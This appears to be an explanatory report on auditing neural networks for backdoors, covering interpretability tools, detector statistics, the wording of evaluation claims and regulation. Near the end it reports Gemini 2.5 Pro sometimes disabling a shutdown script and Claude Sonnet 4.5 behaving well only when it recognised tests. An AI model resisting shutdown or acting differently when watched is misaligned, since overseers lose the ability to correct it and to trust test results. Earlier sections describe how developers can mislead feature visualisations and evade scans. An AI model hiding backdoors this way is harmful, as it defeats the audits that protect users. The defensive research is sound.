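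Labels for neurons have a similar weakness. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that descriptions of BERT's neurons differ between collections of text, even when nobody has tampered with the text. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) altered the images that a labelling tool runs through a network, without changing the network itself. They tested Network Dissection and MILAN, a tool that writes a short description of the images that activate a neuron most.

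Random noise with a standard deviation of 2% of the brightness range changed up to 28% of MILAN's descriptions but only 6% of Network Dissection's labels in a late layer. Calculated changes altered far more. The researchers changed over 80% of Network Dissection's labels in the higher layers by altering fewer than 10% of the images, with no colour value changed by more than 4/255. They changed one neuron's label from "bus" to "bed" by altering 2,532 of 63,296 images.

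Some of the changes to MILAN's descriptions were mild, such as from "plants" to "green grass". But the attack is realistic when an auditor has no suitable images for a specialised network and has to borrow the developer's, as often happens, because a dishonest developer could supply altered ones. Checking the network's accuracy on the altered images wouldn't help much, since it fell by less than 2% in the case Srivastava and colleagues measured. It would be safer for the auditor to collect at least some images independently and see whether the resulting descriptions agree.

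### Synthesised images that mislead

A developer can also alter a network so that a particular interpretability tool gives misleading results. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) modified the image classifier InceptionV1 so that it processes images differently when they are being synthesised for feature visualisations than when they are photographs. The visualisations of its last layer then showed whatever the researchers had chosen, including the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a second network, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

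Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether anybody would modify a network this way in practice, so they also tested an unmodified one, InceptionV1. They fed it the synthesised image for each class and compared the activations with those for photographs. If the image for "cat" shows which features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for the synthesised images were no more similar to those for photographs of the same class than the activations for photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

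They also proved that no improvement to the method can fully solve the problem. A visualisation shows roughly which input activates a neuron most, but little about how the neuron responds to other inputs. Suppose two neurons both reach their maximum activation of 10 on the same synthetic yellow square. On a photograph of a stop sign with a post-it on it, one has an activation of 9 and the other 0. Their visualisations are identical, but only the first could be part of the backdoor. To tell them apart, the evaluator would need more information, such as the neurons' activations on real photographs.

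Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations are not reliable for audits by somebody who didn't train the network, and recommend using them to explore rather than to confirm. The competition results are compatible with this, even though several entrants found secret triggers with synthesised images. The answer "a potted plant" is convincing only because anyone can put one in a photograph and see what the network does. An evaluator who tests every suggestion this way will catch the misleading ones. Visualisations that hide a trigger are more dangerous, because they give the evaluator nothing to test.

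### Training a sparse autoencoder twice

An evaluator who retrains a sparse autoencoder can get a different list of features, because training starts from random weights that depend on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the seed and matched up their features. They counted a feature as shared if the similarity between its direction and its partner's was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical.

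For the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared, compared with 42% for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. When the researchers trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. A sensible description doesn't prove that a feature will reappear. For example, the description of one unshared feature, which responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored well.

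In a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the matching rule was looser and the autoencoders were smaller, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller autoencoders overlap more. The average combines a majority of features that reappeared in nearly every run with a smaller group that reappeared in almost none.

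The unstable features mattered little for the model's ordinary predictions. They fired on about 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and removing many of them hardly raised the model's loss. As a group, they covered much the same range of activations in every run, so two runs may describe the same space using different individual features.

Unstable features may be the ones that matter to someone looking for a backdoor. They tend to respond to particular strings of characters. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features. A trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" is a particular string that hardly ever occurs, so a feature for it could easily be unstable. If that feature appears in 5% of runs, training five autoencoders gives only a 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% chance of finding it at least once. Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable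 autoencoder by pooling features from many runs and keeping the most reproducible ones, but this could remove the feature the evaluator needs.

Neurons have an advantage here because they are part of the network. Two evaluators with the same weights will always find the same neurons, even if they describe them differently.

### An opponent who knows the method

Activation monitors have failed against attackers who knew how the monitors worked. Cryptographic results, such as the proof Khilar cites, also show that, under stated assumptions, no efficient test can find certain backdoors. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this has been proved for any type of model if the tester can only query the model, but for only one specific construction if the tester can read every weight.

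Looking inside a network still has a theoretical advantage. A tester who only sends inputs and reads outputs depends on how often the trigger turns up. According to *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026), a probe on the model's internals avoids that obstacle, and what matters instead is the probe's quality:

quality = share of bad cases flagged + share of good cases cleared − 1

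A probe that flags 90% of bad cases and clears 95% of good ones has a quality of 0.85, while a coin toss has a quality of 0. The evaluator has to measure these rates on known cases. If an opponent has designed a backdoor to evade the probe, the probe's quality on that backdoor could be close to 0, and the evaluator would not find this out from the known cases.

A scan that catches careless attackers is worth running even though some backdoors can provably be hidden, because the proof does not show that most attackers hide them. Hiding a backdoor takes extra work, and the attacker has to know or guess which methods the evaluator will use. Many may not bother if they expect nobody to look. The models in the narrow fine-tuning study were easy to interpret partly because nobody had tried to conceal anything in them.

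The reply is correct but incomplete, because the value of a clean result depends on how many attackers hide their backdoors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 networks have backdoors. A tool catches 80% of the unhidden backdoors and none of the hidden ones, and it raises no false alarms.

| Share of attackers who hide the backdoor | Backdoors caught | Backdoors missed | Chance that a network which passes has a backdoor |
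|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 10% | 72 | 28 | 3.0% |
| 50% | 40 | 60 | 6.3% |
| 90% | 8 | 92 | 9.3% |

The chance was 10% before the scan. Passing the scan cuts it to about a fifth of that if no attackers hide anything, but barely changes it if nearly all of them do. Nobody knows what share of attackers hide something, and known cases are a poor guide because investigators are more likely to find the attackers who hid nothing.

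A backdoor may also be hard to find even if nobody tried to hide it. Szablewski and colleagues did not design their distilled models to defeat any tool, yet the activation oracle was much less accurate on them than on the other models. An attacker who planted a backdoor in a similar way might escape detection without knowing the tool exists.

A positive finding is much less open to these doubts. If a tool flags a yellow square and the sign classifier then classifies stop signs with yellow squares as speed limit signs, the test has confirmed the weakness, however reliable the tool is. If the tool finds no weakness, the evaluator has to judge who might want to attack the network and how much they know. A classifier for sorting holiday photographs probably belongs near the top of the table, and one that a well-funded attacker would want to control belongs near the bottom.

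## What an evaluation report may claim

A company wants to use a language model to rank job applications. It has found a fine-tuned copy of a well-known open model on a public site. The company can download the weights of both models, but the person who made the copy has not published the training data. An evaluator has attacked the copy, scanned its weights and read descriptions of some of its neurons, and found nothing wrong. The managers want to know whether they can use the copy.

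Calling a network safe is a claim about every input anyone might send it. The evaluator has evidence about a much smaller set of attacks, and must name those attacks in the report and state how strong the evidence is.

### Who might attack this model

*Security of AI-Systems* (2022), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), gives examples of features that put an AI system at low, medium or high risk. Applied to this case, the examples point to different risk levels.

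| Feature | In this case | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the model | a public site | high |
| Origin of the training data | unknown | high |
| Source of the inputs | anybody who applies for a job | high |
| Use of the output | a recruiter reads the ranking and decides | low |
| What an applicant learns about the output | only whether they get an interview | low |

The guide warns that these risks can interact, as they do here. Anyone who knows a trigger can type it into a job application. The company can't change where the copy came from, but it can control what the model may do. If the company let the model reject applicants without a recruiter, the fourth row would change from low to high.

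The evaluator should also consider how much effort or money an attack would take. As Berghoff and colleagues point out, an attacker who has an easier way to get the same result will probably use it. For example, an applicant who wants an interview can lie about their qualifications instead of attacking the model. Somebody who publishes a backdoored model has more to gain, because many companies may download it and some will let it run commands or read passwords.

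### What a scan result is worth

Suppose the evaluator scans the copy with the detector of Zeng and colleagues, which flagged 91.4% of edited test copies and 9.7% of clean ones. To interpret the result, the evaluator also needs the base rate, which is the share of such copies that have a backdoor. Nobody knows it. If it is 1 in 1,000, a million copies would divide up like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
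|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 914 | 86 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 96,903 | 902,097 | 999,000 |
| All copies | 97,817 | 902,183 | 1,000,000 |

Only 914 of the 97,817 flagged copies, or 0.93%, have a backdoor. The detector catches most backdoors, but almost all the flagged copies are clean because clean copies are so much more common. Among the copies that pass, 86 out of 902,183 have a backdoor, or about 1 in 10,500.

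The same calculation works for any base rate if the evaluator uses odds, meaning the chance that the copy has a backdoor divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds after the scan = odds before × (chance of this result if backdoored / chance of this result if clean)

For a copy that passes, the fraction is 0.086 / 0.903, or about 0.095. For a flagged copy it is 0.914 / 0.097, or about 9.4.

| Share of copies with a backdoor | Chance of a backdoor if flagged | Chance of a backdoor if not flagged |
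|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 51% | 1 in 95 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.7% | 1 in 1,040 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.93% | 1 in 10,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 1 in 105,000 |

The evaluator has to guess which row applies. An official release from a known developer probably belongs lower in the table than an anonymous copy. Download counts don't help, since Zeng and colleagues warn that popularity is not evidence of safety. A report that gives the detector's two rates and several rows of the table is therefore better than one that gives a single probability based on a guess.

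A flag at these odds justifies further investigation, but not an accusation. The evaluator has the original weights here, so the next step is to check whether a few neurons changed far more than the rest.

### Detectors with the same blind spot

The 91.4% figure comes from copies the researchers had edited in one way. Suppose only half of the backdoors on the site are of this kind, and attackers planted the other half by fine-tuning on poisoned examples. Suppose also that the detector flags the poisoned copies no more often than clean ones. The detector would then catch about 51% of all backdoors, and a clean result would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 1,800. If only a tenth of the backdoors were edits, the chance after a clean result would still be about 1 in 1,100.

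A second scan of the same type adds little, because two scans that both look for strange neurons will tend to miss the same copies. If two clean results with these rates were unrelated, each would multiply the odds by 0.095, and together they would take 1 in 1,000 down to about 1 in 110,000. If the scans give the same result on every copy, the second changes nothing. Even if their mistakes on edited copies were unrelated, both would miss the poisoned half, and the chance would only fall from 1 in 1,800 after one scan to about 1 in 2,000 after two.

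A scan that looks for something else adds much more evidence. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, which searches for memorised triggers, caught 36 of 41 models with one kind of fine-tuned backdoor. If it caught the same share of the poisoned copies here, none of the edited ones, and raised no false alarms, a clean result from both scans would lower the chance of a backdoor to about 1 in 9,200. This assumes that the two scans make unrelated mistakes and that attackers can plant backdoors only by editing or poisoned fine-tuning.

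Berghoff and colleagues give similar advice about running several AI systems in parallel and comparing their answers. They recommend models of different designs, trained on data sets that overlap as little as possible, because adversarial examples often transfer between models. The company could have a second model rank the same applications and ask a recruiter to check any large disagreement. Another fine-tuned copy of the same original model would be a poor choice, because both copies could have inherited the same backdoor.

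### Wording the claims

A claim is defensible if the evaluator's results would justify it even if the model had a backdoor the evaluator missed. "The scan raised no alarm" passes this test, but "the model contains no backdoor" doesn't. Below are some invented results for the job-application model, with the strongest wordings the evidence supports and others that overstate it.

| What the evaluator did | Defensible | Indefensible |
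|---|---|---|
| Attacked the model with altered applications | "Three named attacks, with 2,000 attempts on each of 200 weak applications, moved none into the top ten." | "Applicants can't manipulate the ranking." |
| Scanned the weights, with no alarm | "The scan raised no alarm. In tests it caught 91.4% of copies edited in one particular way." | "The model contains no backdoor." |
| Scanned the weights, with an alarm | "The scan raised an alarm, as it does for about one clean copy in ten." | "Somebody has tampered with the model." |
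| Compared the copy with the original | "No small group of neurons changed far more than the rest." | "The fine-tuning was harmless." |
| Found a phrase that changes the ranking | "This phrase moved 48 of 50 weak applications into the top ten." | "The publisher planted this phrase." |
| Read descriptions of the 100 neurons that changed most | "None of the descriptions suggested a purpose unrelated to recruitment." | "The evaluator understands how the model ranks applicants." |

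An evaluator can measure how reliable the model is on ordinary applications. Suppose it ranks 3,000 randomly chosen past applications without a serious error. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.1%. The report can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the model makes serious errors on fewer than 1 in 1,000 applications of this kind. The claim doesn't cover applications containing a secret trigger, since they are not of this kind. A certificate would support a stronger claim about attacks, but nobody can yet provide a useful one for a large language model that reads whole applications.

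The evaluator also has to state whether the attacks were adaptive. If the company filters hidden text out of applications, for example, the evaluator should state whether the attacks were designed to get past that filter. Berghoff and colleagues warn that evaluators have often applied white-box attacks incorrectly and got misleading results, so the evaluator should also describe how they checked that the attacks were working.

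Robustness results apply to one version of a model, so the report should give the checksum of the file the evaluator tested. Further training may soon make the results out of date. If the company later fine-tunes the model for its own applications, somebody has to repeat the tests.

Put together, the verdict might read:

> The evaluators found no reason to reject this copy of the model for ranking job applications that a recruiter also reads. They looked for altered applications that change the ranking, for edited neurons and for memorised triggers, using the methods and budgets listed below. They did not look for backdoors in the original model, and their methods would probably miss a trigger that is a topic rather than a fixed phrase. The verdict applies only to the file with this checksum and does not cover uses in which the model can send email or run commands.

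Some managers will find this unsatisfying, but they can act on it. They should keep the recruiter and ask for a new evaluation before they connect the model to anything else.

### What official guidance asks for

Berghoff and colleagues recommend that developers record the data, settings, random seeds and intermediate results of training, and protect these records with digital signatures so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. If the data source is trustworthy, someone else can later use the records to show, with high probability, that nobody poisoned the training. They would need at least a sample of the original data and a way to check the intermediate results.

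Such records would support a better claim than any scan in this case, but an anonymous publisher is unlikely to have them. The company could instead get the original model from its developer and fine-tune it on data the company has checked. It would then no longer have to trust the anonymous publisher, though this wouldn't remove a backdoor from the original model.

The same paper treats protections inside the model as the last line of defence. Outside the model, the company can restrict who may change the files and train the recruiter to notice odd rankings. Zeng and colleagues recommend giving an AI agent access to passwords and sensitive files only when it needs them, and logging its commands, file changes and network connections. These precautions limit the damage from a backdoor even if every scan missed it.

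Berghoff and colleagues also recommend using the simplest model that does the job well enough. If a company only needs to know which applicants have a driving licence, a short list of rules that a reviewer can read is enough. For tasks that need a neural network, they doubt anyone will ever be able to certify an arbitrary network as correct. They suggest something like a driving test, which enforces a minimum standard without guaranteeing that a driver will never cause an accident. Regulators would have to decide how much remaining risk to accept, and might ban AI from particularly dangerous uses if the risk exceeds that level.

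NIST's 2025 taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. An evaluator can use its terms to make a claim precise, for instance by writing "poisoning of the fine-tuning data" instead of "tampering". The taxonomy sets no pass mark and doesn't require anyone to interpret a network.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples. A downloaded model would count as a pre-trained component. Article 15 doesn't mention interpretability, so a provider could try to comply using only test results and safeguards.

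The article uses "robustness" more narrowly than most researchers do. It puts errors, faults and inconsistencies under robustness, but adversarial examples and poisoning under cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that robustness research in machine learning deals with unexpected changes in a model's output, whether the cause is adversarial or not. An evaluator who writes "robust" in a report for European regulators should say which meaning applies.

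The company's system would count as high-risk, since the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. But Article 15 doesn't apply to it yet. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, cites delays in preparing technical standards. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. An evaluator therefore can't yet look up how much robustness is "appropriate".

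| Guidance | Force | What it asks for | Is interpretability required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berghoff and colleagues | advice | documented training, protected data, several layers of defence | no, but they expect explanations to help find weaknesses |
| NIST's 2025 report | voluntary reference | common terms for attacks and defences | no |
| Article 15 of the AI Act | law, from December 2027 for recruitment | appropriate robustness and cybersecurity, with measures against poisoning and adversarial examples | not mentioned |

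### Where research effort should go

None of the three documents requires an evaluator to understand the network. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to aim for full understanding anyway or to work on particular tasks where partial understanding is enough.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues for full understanding in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares testing behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture can mislead, whereas a proper debugger shows the programmer at once which assumptions were wrong. Gao also thinks that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working on a new kind of model.

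As evidence of progress, Gao compares two explanations of behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The first, from 2022, needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the feed-forward layers. The second, from OpenAI's recent method, needs only about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, OpenAI trained new models to be easy to interpret, whereas the 2022 study explained an existing one. Gao also says that every current technique scores zero on the strictest existing tests of understanding.

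Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on full understanding as its main goal in 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues recommend choosing a concrete task with a measurable result and trying the simplest methods first, then developing complicated ones only if those fail. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged mainly by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few features. In hindsight, the team thinks this told it little about the tools' usefulness. It had expected classifiers built on the learned features to cope better with unfamiliar data, as an evaluator would want from a backdoor detector, but they mostly did not.

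Even a partial understanding of a model can help evaluators interpret a test result. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. It had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction linked to this recognition from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Although the 0% was an accurate test result, a report based only on it would have understated the model's tendency to misbehave.

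Sometimes the simplest method is to read a model's written reasoning, without looking inside the network. The DeepMind team did this to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When the team told it that the shutdown came first, it always complied. But this approach depends on written reasoning, and Lindsey notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

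Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that a method can do well on a measurable task and still fail outside it. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss a model that lies without announcing it. The TrojAI detectors that overfitted to their examples had a similar problem.

The strongest objection to Gao's goal for backdoors comes from a reader's reply to his essay. The reader argues that answering even one question about a model with certainty requires showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model could change the answer. A backdoor could change it. OpenAI's researchers test an explanation by replacing everything outside it with average activations from ordinary text, then checking whether the model still behaves as before. An explanation of how the model ranks applications could pass this test even if a backdoor elsewhere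 in the network can override it, because the averages would remove the backdoor's effect.

So even an accurate partial explanation wouldn't justify claiming that "the model contains no backdoor". Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the potential benefit is worth the gamble. In December 2026 Lindsey reported that Anthropic's team, which had also long aimed at full understanding, had shifted substantially towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

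The company can't wait for full understanding, so task-focused research is more useful to it now. With known-answer tests, its evaluator can at least report a detection rate. But better rates alone won't cover a kind of backdoor that nobody has thought to test for, so some researchers have good reason to keep working on Gao's problem. Nanda and colleagues don't want that work to stop either.
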